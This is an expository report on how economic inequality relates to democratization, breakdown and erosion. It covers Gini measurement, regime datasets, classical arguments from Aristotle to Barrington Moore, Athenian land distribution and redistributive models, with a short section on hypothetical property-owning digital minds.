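# Economic Inequality, Democratic Survival and Inequality Between Humans and AI

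## Inequality, democratic survival and digital members defined

Economic inequality is the uneven division of income or wealth within a society. Political thinkers since Aristotle have argued that democracies last longer where citizens are roughly equal, or where a broad middle class stands between the rich and the poor. Social scientists have tested versions of this claim against the historical record, with mixed results. The claim may also bear on digital minds, meaning machine minds that might one day hold property and take part in public life, because some of them could be vastly richer than any human.

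All the evidence on this question comes from human societies. It is hard to interpret because studies that seem to disagree often measure different kinds of inequality or are meant to explain different political events.

### Income, wealth and top shares

Income is the flow of money and other resources a person receives over a year, from sources such as work, property and pensions, while wealth is the stock of what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) defines personal wealth as financial assets, such as deposits, bonds and shares, plus housing and business ownership, minus debts. Its main measure of income is income after pensions and unemployment insurance but before income and wealth taxes. A second measure subtracts all taxes and adds other public benefits, including health care.

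The simplest way to describe a distribution is by the share each group receives or owns. According to the same report, the tenth of people with the highest incomes worldwide received 53% of all income in 2025, and the tenth with the most wealth owned 75% of all personal wealth. The poorest half had 8% of the income and 2% of the wealth. In the United States, the top tenth has about 47% of income and 70% of wealth, and the top 1% has about 21% of income and 35% of wealth.

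Wealth is more concentrated than income, and the wealthiest people do not always have the highest incomes. Some of the world's richest people declare fairly modest incomes while their fortunes grow through rising asset prices, which national income statistics leave out. A study that looks only at income can therefore miss much of the economic power that the old claim about democracy is about.

### The Gini coefficient

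Most cross-country studies summarize inequality with one number, the Gini coefficient. It runs from 0, where all incomes are equal, to 1, where one person has all the income, though many authors report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

The Gini coefficient comes from a graph called the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income that the poorest 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the population receive together. In the example in Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient*, the poorest fifth earn 5% of income and the richest fifth earn 50%, so the curve passes well below the straight diagonal that perfect equality would produce. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal.

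For a society of two groups the calculation becomes very short. Suppose everyone inside each group has the same income. The richer group makes up a share p of the population and receives a share s of the income. The Lorenz curve then consists of two straight lines, which meet where the poorer group ends, at 1 − p of the people and 1 − s of the income. The area beneath them is (1 − s + p)/2. The triangle under the diagonal has area 1/2, so A is (s − p)/2, and dividing by 1/2 gives:

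G = s − p

If 10% of people receive 50% of the income, the Gini coefficient is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If a hundred coins were divided this way among a hundred people, ten people would hold five coins each and the other ninety would hold a little over half a coin each, a ratio of nine to one.

Real groups are never equal inside. Alvaredo (2010), in *A Note on the Relationship between Top Income Shares and the Gini*, proves a general version that allows for this, provided that everyone in the richer group has more than anyone outside it:

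G = (s − p) + G₁ps + G₂(1 − p)(1 − s)

Here G₁ is the Gini coefficient among the rich and G₂ the one among everybody else. The term s − p is between-group inequality, the part that comes from the difference in the two groups' average incomes. The other two terms are within-group inequality and cannot be negative, so the whole society's Gini coefficient is at least s − p. If both groups in the example had an internal Gini coefficient of 0.30, the society's coefficient would rise from 0.40 to 0.55, and nearly all of the increase would come from inequality among the ninety.

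The weight on inequality among the rich is p times s, which is tiny when the rich are few. So the Gini coefficient barely changes if one member of a very small group at the top takes most of the group's income instead of all members sharing it evenly. It is also a poor measure of how rich the rich are. The three societies below, each with two internally equal groups, all have the same coefficient.

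| Richer group's share of people | Its share of income | Income of a rich member compared with anyone else's | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 6 times | 0.40 |
| 10% | 50% | 9 times | 0.40 |
| 1% | 41% | about 69 times | 0.40 |

These places would have very different politics. In the top row the rich are nearly a majority of voters, while in the bottom row they have almost no votes and an enormous amount of money. Rau and Stokes point out in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2024) that in real countries, too, a high coefficient can reflect either a very small elite or a large upper class, so they check their results against the income and wealth shares of the top 1%, the top 10% and the bottom half. The ambiguity would matter even more in a community whose richer group was digital, since nobody knows how many members that group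 would have.

Two Gini coefficients are comparable only when they use the same kind of income and the same kind of source. Rau and Stokes give the United States a Gini coefficient of 38.4 in 2017, against 26.4 for Sweden, while Alvaredo gives the United States 63.2 in 2006. Most of the gap between the two US figures comes from what each one counts. Rau and Stokes use incomes after taxes and transfers. Alvaredo uses survey data for the bottom 99% and tax records, including capital gains, for the top 1%, whose incomes surveys tend to understate. The choice also affects trends. Between 1976 and 2006, the US coefficient rose by 6.2 points in the survey data alone, after adjustment for a change in survey methods, and by 11.8 points in the series corrected with tax records.

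### Democratization, breakdown and erosion

"Inequality is bad for democracy" could mean at least three things. It could mean that unequal dictatorships are less likely to undergo democratization, the change from an undemocratic regime to a democratic one. It could mean that unequal democracies are more likely to suffer breakdown, the end of a democracy through a coup, an elected leader's seizure of power or some other route. Or it could mean that elected leaders in unequal countries find it easier to cause erosion, the gradual weakening of the courts, the press, the legislature and the conduct of elections while the country remains, at least for a time, a democracy.

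The three outcomes need separate treatment because they appear to have different causes. Boix, Miller and Rosato, in *A Complete Dataset of Political Regimes, 1800-2007* (2013), cite earlier research that links economic development more strongly to whether democracies survive than to whether dictatorships democratize. In the decades when coups were the main danger, old democracies were much safer than new ones, but Rau and Stokes find no sign that a democracy's age protects it from erosion. Inequality, too, could easily matter for one outcome but not another.

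Researchers who study democratization and breakdown usually rely on a yes-or-no coding of regimes. Boix and colleagues count a country as democratic if it meets three conditions:

- voters elect the executive, directly or indirectly, and it answers to them or to a legislature;
- elections to the legislature, or to a directly elected executive, are free and fair;
- a majority of adult men has the right to vote.

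A country must meet all the conditions to count as a democracy. Imperial Germany had competitive elections and universal male suffrage, but its chancellor answered only to the emperor, so the dataset lists the country as authoritarian until 1919. Chile required voters to be literate, so it met the suffrage condition only around 1909, when census figures first showed that a majority of men could read. The coders classify each country as of 31 December each year and date a new democracy from the day its elected government takes office. A change from authoritarian to democratic counts as a democratization, and the reverse counts as a breakdown.

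This method lets readers see why a country passed or failed, which is rarely possible when someone picks a cut-off on a long numerical scale. It also lets scholars classify countries as far back as 1800. The suffrage rule is a compromise, as its makers acknowledge, because requiring votes for women, or for all men, would leave hardly any democracies before the First World War.

A yes-or-no coding cannot show changes within a democracy or a dictatorship. Venezuela's democracy deteriorated steadily after Hugo Chávez took power in 1999, but a dataset of this kind can record only the year in which the country stopped qualifying as a democracy. It also treats a dictatorship that liberalized and then reversed course the same as one that never liberalized. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues raise this objection against the whole approach in *Episodes of regime transformation* (2023).

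The main alternative is to have experts rate many separate features of a political system. The largest such effort is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts help it measure over 600 attributes of democracy (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). V-Dem combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its electoral index covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. Its liberal index adds the rule of law and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

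A scale like this picks up gradual change, but Maerz and colleagues point out that a model of yearly changes treats a shift of 0.05 as the same event in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 in 2019, as in Denmark, which scored 0.90. They instead look for sustained episodes of change. An episode begins when the electoral index moves by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total movement reaches 0.10. It ends when the score stalls for five years or turns back sharply. They find 680 episodes in both directions between 1900 and 2019, and only 32% of them led to a change from autocracy to democracy or the reverse. Studies that count only completed transitions leave out the rest, which either stopped short of such a change or took place in democracies that were becoming more democratic or autocracies that were becoming more autocratic.

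Erosion requires a narrower rule, because scores can also fall through civil disorder or a corruption scandal. Rau and Stokes follow the political scientist Melis Laebens's method, which uses twelve V-Dem indicators. Five concern the courts and the legislature, such as whether the government complies with high court rulings and whether it purges judges. Seven concern voters, media and civil society, such as censorship, the harassment of journalists and the independence of the election authority. A country qualifies as eroding if at least one indicator in each set has fallen within five years by more than the uncertainty in the ratings would readily explain, and if the country was not an autocracy when the leader first won office. Laebens then reviews the qualifying cases and removes those where the decline was unrelated to a leader's grab for power.

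The result is 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average. By 2020, Venezuela was the only one of these countries no longer counted as a democracy in the yes-or-no data, so a study of breakdown would have missed the erosion in the other 21.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned whether expert ratings capture trends reliably, since a coder's mood about the state of the world may affect the scores. Lists of countries where democracy is eroding also differ somewhat. Rau and Stokes include India, the Philippines and Senegal, which Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman leave out, but recoding those three does not change Rau and Stokes's results.

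By V-Dem's count, the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries as moving towards autocracy and 18 as moving towards democracy. The 44 include autocracies that are becoming harsher, so not all of them are eroding democracies.

### Digital members and AI systems that humans own

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses "digital minds" to mean machine minds that have conscious experiences and desires and can reason and make their own decisions. Such minds might matter morally in their own right, unlike a tool, which matters only to its user. In this report, a digital member is a digital mind that belongs to a political community and can own property, whether or not it can vote.

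This differs from the more familiar prospect in which AI systems produce great wealth and a small number of humans own them. Suppose a group of AI systems earns a billion dollars a year. If humans own the systems, the billion is human income and appears in the ordinary statistics on top shares. The political problem is then one of very rich people, which has a long historical record. If the systems are digital members who keep what they earn, the distribution among humans might not change at all. The community as a whole would still become far more unequal, because the new members would have a much higher average income than the humans.

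The size of that group would also be unstable. Shulman and Bostrom stress that software is quick and cheap to copy where hardware is available, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Human owners of AI, by contrast, remain few, and each has at most one vote.

Some arrangements would fall in between. A digital member might hold a fortune in its own name but do whatever the company that made it wants, so that its wealth would, in political terms, belong to the company. An AI system might also run a human's investments with so little supervision that the owner's control was mainly nominal. Legal title determines which case a community is formally in, but the political effects depend on who decides how the money is spent.

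Digital members are hypothetical today. Shulman and Bostrom thought in 2020 that digital minds might become a practical reality in the foreseeable future, and that some might already exist to a very limited extent. But the AI systems now in use are property, no political community counts them as members, and what they earn goes to the people and companies that own them.

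## The middle-class argument from Aristotle to Barrington Moore

Aristotle, who taught in democratic Athens in the fourth century BC, made the best-known early argument that a stable state needs a large middle class. Later authors adapted it in different ways, and a country can meet one version's conditions but not another's. Some focus on the number of people in the middle, others on the gap between rich and poor. James Harrington and Jean-Jacques Rousseau worried about poor people who depend on somebody richer for a living. The American sociologist Barrington Moore, writing in 1966, thought the deciding factor was a commercial class strong enough to act independently of the landowners.

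### A large middle

In Book IV of the *Politics*, Aristotle divides citizens into the very rich, the very poor and the people in between, and argues that most states do best when the people in between are in charge. Part of his argument is that children who grow up in luxury never learn to obey, even at school, while the very poor are too humbled to know how to command. He thinks a city of only these two groups is a city of masters and slaves, where the rich despise the poor and the poor envy them. Greek citizens who shared power held office for a time and then obeyed whoever held it next, and Aristotle trusted the people in between to do both well.

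Aristotle also argues that people of middling wealth do not covet their neighbours' goods, and nobody plots to take theirs. Where they are stronger than the rich and poor combined, or at least than either alone, they can tip the balance and stop either extreme from taking over. Rich and poor will never agree to rule in turn, because neither trusts the other, but both can accept someone in the middle as an arbiter.

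Aristotle recommended a "polity" rather than a democracy, which he defined as rule by the poor in their own interest. A polity combined democratic rules with oligarchic ones. For example, it might fill offices by election, which the Greeks considered oligarchic, but set no property requirement for candidates. He thought democracies outlasted oligarchies because their middle class was larger and had a greater share in government. His evidence is thin. He notes that some of the best lawgivers, such as Solon of Athens, were of middling rank, and that large cities suffer less from faction than small ones. He also concedes that the middle constitution had existed rarely, if ever, because few cities had a large enough middle class.

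The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset brought the argument into modern social science in a 1959 article, *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*. He split the countries of Europe and the English-speaking world into stable democracies and the rest, divided Latin America by a looser standard, and compared the groups' wealth, industry, schooling and urbanization. In Europe and the English-speaking world, the stable democracies had an average income per head of $695, against $308 for the other countries. In Latin America, the more democratic group averaged $171 and the stable dictatorships $119.

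Lipset explained this partly by the shape of the class structure, which is a pyramid with a wide base of poor people in a poor society and becomes a diamond, widest in the middle, as the society grows richer. He argued that a large middle class rewards moderate parties and penalizes extreme ones. He also thought that workers with some economic security could wait for gradual reform, and that the upper classes in a rich country found it easier to accept poorer people as fellow citizens with a right to govern.

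His main figures all measured economic development, not the size of the middle class. The middle class was part of his explanation of why development and democracy went together. A comparison at one point in time also cannot show whether wealth helps create democracies or only helps existing ones survive.

Lipset traced his argument to Aristotle, but he made wealth a condition. *Economic (In)Equality and Democracy* (2018), a study of poverty in Athens, sets Aristotle's passage on the middling beside one from Lipset's book *Political Man* (1960). Lipset writes that men since Aristotle have held that only a wealthy society with few citizens in real poverty can resist demagogues. In his passage, Aristotle calls for a large middle class and does not mention how wealthy the city is, so a poor country of small farmers would meet his condition but not Lipset's.

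A large middle class need not be moderate. In *Political Man*, Lipset himself described fascism as an extremism of the centre, with its base among shopkeepers, small farmers and others squeezed between big business and organized labour. As the Nazi vote rose between 1928 and 1932, Germany's liberal middle-class parties collapsed. In *Who Voted for Hitler?* (1982), the sociologist Richard Hamilton disputed the emphasis on the lower middle class because he found that Nazi support in the big cities was strongest in the wealthiest districts. Both accounts conflict with the idea that people with some property reliably vote against extremists.

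### Property and dependence

The English republican Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), argued that political power follows the ownership of land. If one man owns about three-quarters of a country's land, the natural result is absolute monarchy. If a nobility owns that much, king and nobles share power. If ownership is so widespread that no small group owns more than everyone else, the country becomes a republic. Harrington reasoned that people who need bread serve whoever provides it, so whoever owns the land can feed an army and command it. A government that does not match the distribution of land has to rely on force.

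Harrington wrote seven years after the execution of Charles I and used the theory to explain the English Civil War. Henry VII had weakened the lords' hold on their armed followers, Henry VIII had broken up the monasteries, and much land had passed to smaller owners. By the 1640s, in his account, the nobility could no longer support the monarchy. In the 1940s and 1950s, the historians R. H. Tawney and Hugh Trevor-Roper argued over whether the smaller landowners had gained as much as Harrington's explanation implies, but the evidence was too patchy to settle the question.

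Harrington proposed an agrarian law to keep a republic stable. It would divide large estates among heirs until none yielded more than £2,000 a year, which he reckoned would always leave the country with at least 5,000 landowners. An owner at the limit would still have had at least a hundred times a labourer's income. The law would stop a few families from outweighing everybody else, but it would do little about the gap between the ordinary landowner and the landless.

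Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), set a different limit: "no citizen shall ever be wealthy enough to buy another", and none poor enough to have to sell himself. He said this did not mean equal fortunes. He was concerned that the rich could buy political support. In his theory, a republic needs citizens who judge the common good for themselves, and people who would go hungry without a patron's money will back whatever the patron wants. In a footnote he adds that the very rich and the destitute always appear together, and that public liberty is bought and sold between them. He also thought that inequality grows if left alone, so legislation should always counteract it.

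Rousseau's condition concerns both ends of the distribution. A guaranteed income that let anyone refuse an employer or a patron would largely meet it, even if the largest fortunes stayed the same, though Harrington would still have objected to those fortunes.

Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, used "equality of conditions" in a looser sense in *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), mainly to mean the absence of hereditary ranks. Some Americans were much richer than others, but the law did not recognize a nobility and fortunes changed hands quickly. Much like Aristotle, he expected such a society to be stable because most people would own enough to want order and too little to attract envy. But he thought it might not be free, because people who were equal but isolated might accept a mild despotism that took care of them.

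Tocqueville's main worry about inequality was that factories would create a new aristocracy. He argued that making goods cheaply requires large workshops and a fine division of labour. A man who spends twenty years making heads for pins becomes very good at it and unfit for anything else, while the owner, who has to oversee an ever larger business, becomes more capable. Each year the two have less in common, and the worker depends more on the owner. "What is this but aristocracy?" Tocqueville asks. Equality in the rest of society speeds this up, because people of modest means want cheap manufactured goods, and supplying them makes the manufacturers rich.

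Tocqueville called the new aristocracy of manufacturers one of the harshest in history. The old landed nobility had felt bound to help its dependants, but manufacturers owed their workers only wages and left them to public charity when their labour was no longer needed. He also called this aristocracy one of the "least dangerous", because manufacturers were always going bankrupt or retiring, so they had no common traditions or purposes and could not act as a group. Their workers depended on having an employer, but not on any particular one. In the preceding chapter, Tocqueville adds that wealth in democracies often keeps its owners out of politics.

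His reassurance therefore rests on two assumptions, that large fortunes do not last and that their owners do not organize. He seems to have known that neither was guaranteed. He ends the chapter by advising the friends of democracy to keep watching the manufacturers, because if permanent inequality ever returned, it would come from them.

### Landlords, merchants and workers

The line "No bourgeois, no democracy" comes from Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966). Moore's bourgeoisie were the merchants, manufacturers and other townspeople who lived from commerce. He compared the histories of a few large countries to find out whether this class could stand up to the landowners or would need their protection. Unlike Lipset, he was not interested in how large the class was.

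Moore found three routes into the modern world. England, France and the United States reached parliamentary democracy through the English Civil War, the French Revolution and the American Civil War, which broke or transformed the old landed order. Germany and Japan industrialized under landlords and state officials, with the bourgeoisie as a junior partner, and ended in fascism. In Russia and China, commerce stayed weak, a huge peasantry survived, and peasant revolts brought communists to power. India fitted none of these routes because it was a democracy but had not yet industrialized much.

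The difference began with how landlords responded to the market. English landowners who wanted to sell wool enclosed common land, pushed peasants off it and hired labour or rented to commercial farmers. They did not need the state to keep workers in place, and many went into business with merchants. The Junkers, the landlords of eastern Prussia, made money from grain by binding peasants to their estates. Moore called this farming labour-repressive. Landlords who practise it depend on police, courts and soldiers, and have good reason to fear free labourers and voters. When German industrialists later wanted tariffs, naval contracts and help against the labour movement, they allied with the Junkers instead of opposing them.

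Enclosure removed the peasants, a class that might have supported a reactionary government or a communist revolution. Moore considered the process harsh and insisted that the democratic route had victims too.

Moore left out small countries because he thought larger powers shaped their politics. This exclusion helped his theory, since Norway and Sweden became democracies without a bourgeois revolution, and independent farmers were important in both. His argument also neglects the difference between having a parliament and being a democracy. England had a powerful parliament by 1689, but about four in five men still could not vote after the 1832 Reform Act.

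*Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), by the sociologists Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens, replies to Moore by comparing Western Europe and the former British settler colonies with South America, Central America and the Caribbean, and asking which classes pushed for universal suffrage. Large landlords who relied on cheap labour opposed it most consistently, as Moore would have expected. The bourgeoisie often wanted a parliament that answered to people like themselves, but then resisted giving workers the vote. The organized working class supported universal suffrage most consistently. In this account, economic development helps democracy because it weakens landlords and brings workers together in factories and towns where they can organize.

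Britain illustrates the point fairly well. The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to much of the middle class. From 1838 the Chartists, a largely working-class movement, petitioned for votes for all men. Their 1842 petition had more than three million signatures, but Parliament rejected it, and men did not get the vote on equal terms until 1918.

In this comparison, the middle class appears as an unreliable ally of democracy. In South America it often led the first campaigns for a wider franchise, but it later supported coups when workers or the poor seemed to threaten its position. Workers did not always support democracy either. In Argentina many of them followed Juan Perón, an elected president with authoritarian habits, and in Mexico the ruling party absorbed the unions. In *Paths toward Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Ruth Berins Collier also found that in several early cases governments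 widened the vote for their own electoral advantage, with little pressure from labour.

So the working class pushed harder for full suffrage than Moore acknowledged, though it seldom won alone. Landlords are the most consistent opponents in both books. Economists and political scientists later modeled parts of this class conflict formally and tested the role of landed elites statistically.

### How the tests come apart

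In a hypothetical country of 1,000 households, 990 own farms worth 100 each, enough for a family to live on, and ten magnates own estates worth 30,000 each. Almost everyone belongs to the middle, so the country does very well by Aristotle's count. Nobody has to sell himself to eat, which satisfies the half of Rousseau's condition that concerns the poor. Yet the magnates own 75% of the land, the proportion at which Harrington expected a few owners to rule. The two-group formula gives a Gini coefficient of 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.74. If the magnates grow their crops with forced labour from abroad, there may also be no independent bourgeoisie.

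Real countries have combined inequality and dependence in other ways. Communist Czechoslovakia had one of the most equal income distributions in the industrial world, but nearly everyone depended on the state for work, and it could end the career of anyone who objected. Britain before the First World War had the opposite combination. The richest tenth owned about 90% of private wealth, according to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), and manual workers and their families were a large majority of the population. But Britain had a strong commercial class, and within two decades it gave all adults the vote.

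A researcher who relies on Gini coefficients is therefore testing only the part of the tradition about the size of the gap. To test Harrington's idea, the researcher would need data on how many people own the land or capital, and to test Rousseau's, data on how many people could get by if they lost their employer or landlord.

### Equality among Athenian citizens

Athens, where Aristotle did much of his work, seems a natural place to check his argument. No land register survives, so historians reconstruct the distribution of property from scattered figures. Gallego, in *El campesinado y la distribución de la tierra en la Atenas* (2016), starts from two property qualifications that governments under Macedonian domination imposed late in the fourth century BC. One required property worth 2,000 drachmas for citizenship, and about 9,000 men qualified. He uses records of land sales to convert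 2,000 drachmas into a farm of about 3.6 hectares, then fits his estimates to roughly 90,000 hectares of usable private land.

| Land owned by the household | Share of citizen households | Share of private land |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8.1 hectares | 10% | 49% |
| 1.8 to 8.1 hectares | 60% | 48% |
| Less than 1.8 hectares | 13% | 3.5% |
| None | 17% | 0% |

On these figures, the owners of small and medium farms outnumbered everyone else combined, which is the best case in Aristotle's account. The archaeologist Lin Foxhall had earlier estimated that 9% of households owned 35% of the land and 23% owned none. The two sets of numbers are fairly similar, but Foxhall sees a society whose inequality contradicted its ideal of the citizen farmer, while Gallego considers the distribution reasonably equal by historical standards. The conclusion depends largely on whether farmers with 8 to 16 hectares,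 who were about 5% of households and owned 13% of the land, count as rich.

Gallego reports a Gini coefficient of 0.441, but his formula gives equal weight to eight groups that range from 300 to 9,000 households. Calculating the coefficient from the area under the Lorenz curve, using his own figures, gives about 0.58. This higher figure weakens his comparison with other farming societies, several of which had lower coefficients, although many of those coefficients leave out people without land. Among Athenian households that owned land, the coefficient is about 0.50. These Athenian figures cover only land, and Gallego cites the historian Geoffrey Kron's estimate of 0.708 for all kinds of wealth.

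All these numbers are for citizens and their families. Citizens were free adult men of Athenian birth, and there were roughly 30,000 of them. Women, resident foreigners and slaves could not vote. Resident foreigners as a rule could not own land either, and slaves were themselves property.

Fochesato and Bowles (2026), in *Accounting for uncertainty and bias in archaeological and historical evidence*, use a simple adjustment for records that omit people without wealth. If such people are a share z of the full population, and G is the coefficient among everybody else, then:

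Adjusted G = G(1 − z) + z

The people with nothing add a flat stretch at the start of the Lorenz curve and squeeze the rest of it to the right. The number of slaves in Athens is very uncertain. An ancient figure of 400,000 is too high to be credible, and modern estimates mostly fall between 60,000 and 100,000. If there were 80,000 slaves and about 115,000 members of citizen families, z is 0.41, and the coefficient for land rises from 0.58 to about 0.75. The full range of modern estimates gives 0.73 to 0.78. This calculation is rough, and that range reflects only uncertainty about the number of slaves. Fochesato and Bowles allow for several sources of error at once when they estimate wealth inequality in Akkadian Mesopotamia, and their plausible range is 0.51 to 0.88.

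Income gives a more favourable picture. Ober (2022), in *Economic Development in Antiquity*, estimates the Gini coefficient of income in late classical Athens at 0.38. His model, which he describes as a best guess, includes slaves and foreigners. Most people in ancient societies lived close to subsistence, which limited how unequal incomes could be without anyone starving. By his estimates, Athens was further from that limit than imperial Rome or premodern England, France and Holland. The 0.38 is probably somewhat low, since the model ignores differences within its 34 income groups. The model also assigns slaves incomes of 75 to 450 drachmas a year, so a slave who ate as well as a poor citizen would barely raise the coefficient, even though the slave could be sold.

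Athens's political history only partly fits Aristotle's argument. Oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 BC, during a long war with Sparta, and again in 404, after Athens had lost. The Athenians restored it within about a year each time. Soon after the second restoration, they rejected a proposal to limit citizenship to landowners, which would have excluded about 5,000 men. The democracy then lasted about 80 years, until Macedon defeated Athens and took the vote from poorer citizens by force. Relative equality among citizens may have helped the democracy last, but the democracy may also have helped maintain that equality, since Athens taxed the rich to pay for warships and festivals.

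Aristotle's argument about the balance between rich and poor also depends on who belongs to the community. The owners of small and medium farms were 60% of citizen households, but in Ober's model they and their families were only about 30% of the population. They could hold the balance because slaves and foreigners, nearly half the population, had no political power. Harrington drew a similar line when he excluded servants from citizenship in Oceana. Tocqueville, however, considered the people whom American equality left out. He predicted that if the United States ever had a great revolution, the cause would be the unequal condition of its Black population.

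## How fear of redistribution can block or end democracy

The landlords in Moore's history resisted democracy because they depended on cheap, obedient labour. In later theories, known as redistributive models, rich people of every kind have a reason to resist it because poor voters could tax them, and this conflict over taxation leads to regime change. The best-known versions come from the political scientist Carles Boix, in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), and from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. Both build on an older theory of how majorities vote on taxes.

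### Why a majority votes for taxes

In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, Meltzer and Richard (1981) wanted to explain why taxes and public spending had grown faster than the economy in most countries with elected governments. They imagined a government whose only task is to take the same percentage of everybody's earnings and pay the money back in equal amounts. Anyone who earns less than the mean gets back more than they paid, and anyone who earns more gets back less.

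Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150. The mean is 50 and the median is 30. If nobody changes how much they work, a 20% tax raises enough to pay everyone 10. The person in the middle pays 6 and receives 10, and only the richest of the five ends up worse off. In real income distributions, too, a few very high incomes usually pull the mean above the median.

The person who earns 30 is the median voter, the one whose preferred tax rate is in the middle. Poorer people want a rate at least as high as hers and richer people want one no higher, so her preferred rate beats any other in a head-to-head majority vote.

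If people earned the same whatever the tax, the median voter would vote for 100% and everyone would end up with 50. But in Meltzer and Richard's model, people work less when they keep less of what they earn, and some stop working and live on the payment. She therefore raises the tax only until another percentage point would cost her as much in earnings as it added to her payment. Even a voter with no earnings would choose a rate below 100%, because at 100% there would be nothing to tax.

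Taxes should therefore rise when mean income rises further above the median. They should also rise when poorer people gain the vote, because this makes the median voter poorer. People with high incomes can then expect to pay more tax.

### A country of two groups

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), simplify the population to two groups. The rich are a fraction δ of the people, less than half, and receive a share θ of the income. The Gini coefficient before taxes is then θ − δ, by the two-group formula. Everyone pays the same tax rate τ and receives the same payment. Taxation also wastes a share C(τ) of national income, through administration, corruption and weaker incentives to work and invest, and the waste grows faster as the rate rises. If ȳ is the mean income, a household that earns y ends up with:

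(1 − τ)y + (τ − C(τ))ȳ

A slightly higher tax takes money from the household in proportion to y. It adds to the payment in proportion to (1 − C′(τ))ȳ, where C′(τ) is the extra waste caused by the increase. A poor household prefers the rate at which the two effects balance. Since it earns (1 − θ)/(1 − δ) times the mean, that rate satisfies:

C′(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ)/(1 − δ) = (θ − δ)/(1 − δ)

The larger the share of income that goes to the rich, the higher the tax rate the poor want. The rich earn more than the mean income, so they want no tax. In a democracy the poor can outvote the rich and get the rate they want, while in a dictatorship of the rich the rate is zero.

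The next step is to work out what democracy costs the rich. A rich household earns θȳ/δ. It pays τ of that in tax and gets (τ − C(τ))ȳ back. Dividing the net loss by what the household earns gives the share of its income that it loses:

[τ(θ − δ) + δC(τ)]/θ

The rich can also use force to keep everyone else from voting, which costs them a share κ of their income. If they must choose between repression and democracy, they repress when κ is smaller than their loss from democracy.

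For example, if the rich are a tenth of the population (δ = 0.1), the mean income is 100, and the waste is C(τ) = τ²/2, then the extra waste C′(τ) is τ. The poor therefore choose a tax of (θ − 0.1)/0.9.

| Share of income the rich receive (θ) | Income before tax: poor, rich | Tax the poor choose | Income in a democracy: poor, rich | Rich repress if it costs them less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78, 300 | 22% | 80, 253 | 0.16 of their income |
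| 0.6 | 44, 600 | 56% | 60, 307 | 0.49 of their income |
| 0.9 | 11, 900 | 89% | 51, 149 | 0.83 of their income |

In the top row, the poor gain only 2 from having the vote, and the rich would accept democracy unless repression was cheap. In the bottom row, the tax wastes about 40% of national income. The poor still vote for it because they had so little to begin with, and the rich would bear ruinous repression costs to avoid it. The exact figures depend on the arbitrary choice of waste function, but the threshold rises with inequality for any function of the kind Acemoglu and Robinson assume.

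### Revolution and the promise to redistribute

So far the rich have no reason to allow democracy, since they do best by keeping power and paying nothing. In the model, the threat of revolution gives them one. A revolution destroys a share μ of national income, the poor divide the rest among themselves, and the rich get nothing. Each poor household would have (1 − μ)ȳ/(1 − δ) after a revolution, compared with (1 − θ)ȳ/(1 − δ) without one. The poor therefore gain from a revolution if θ, the share of income the rich receive, is greater than μ.

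In the middle row of the table, a poor household has 44 now. If a revolution would destroy half of national income, the household would have 56 after a revolution and 60 in a democracy, so giving the poor the vote is enough to prevent a revolution. A rich household has 600 now and would have 307 in a democracy. If repression costs it 40% of its income, it keeps 360 and will choose repression. If repression costs 55%, it keeps 270 and will prefer to give everyone the vote.

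The rich could also stay in power and offer to share some of their income. If the poor could count on receiving the money, an offer that brought them up to 56 would be enough, and it would cost the rich much less than democracy.

The poor can threaten to revolt only some of the time. Uprisings need organization, momentum, and an army that is unable or unwilling to stop them. These conditions tend to occur together in a depression or after a lost war, and then pass. Once the danger is over, the rich have no reason to keep redistributing, and the poor know this in advance. If a poor household in the example thinks there is an even chance that the rich will keep their word, a promise to redistribute as much as a democracy would is worth about 52 to it, less than the 56 it could get by revolting.

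This is the commitment problem. The rich would like to make a binding promise, and the poor would accept one, but nobody can enforce it against the people who hold power. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem by moving the decision to people who want the redistribution to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in the chapter *Our Argument*, quote the Chartist J. R. Stephens, who in 1839 called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question". Stephens wanted every working man to have a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner. He could have demanded those things directly, but the rich might have taken them back once the protests ended.

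The same logic applies to conflicts that have little to do with the poor. The English Parliament deposed James II in 1688 with the help of a Dutch army that was unlikely to return whenever a king abused his power. Parliament used its temporary strength to take control of taxes and make its own meetings regular, which limited what later kings could do.

Giving people the vote is a good commitment only if the vote is hard to take away. Acemoglu and Robinson think it usually is, because people build organizations around it. After Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867, the Conservatives and Liberals set up local clubs and national networks to win over the new voters. Such organizations would lose most of their value if elections ended, so their members have a reason to defend elections, and they already know how to act together.

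Concessions can also fail when the poor do not know how strong the government is. They may take an offer of money as a sign that it is too weak to repress them, and press harder. A government that understands this will either use force or give them the vote instead.

Many extensions of the vote happened during serious unrest, which is historical evidence for this part of the theory. Crowds surrounded the Swedish parliament during the vote on the 1866 reform, and a strike preceded the 1909 reform. Germany became a democracy after the First World War, when many ordinary men had weapons and military training. The British prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity of revolution."

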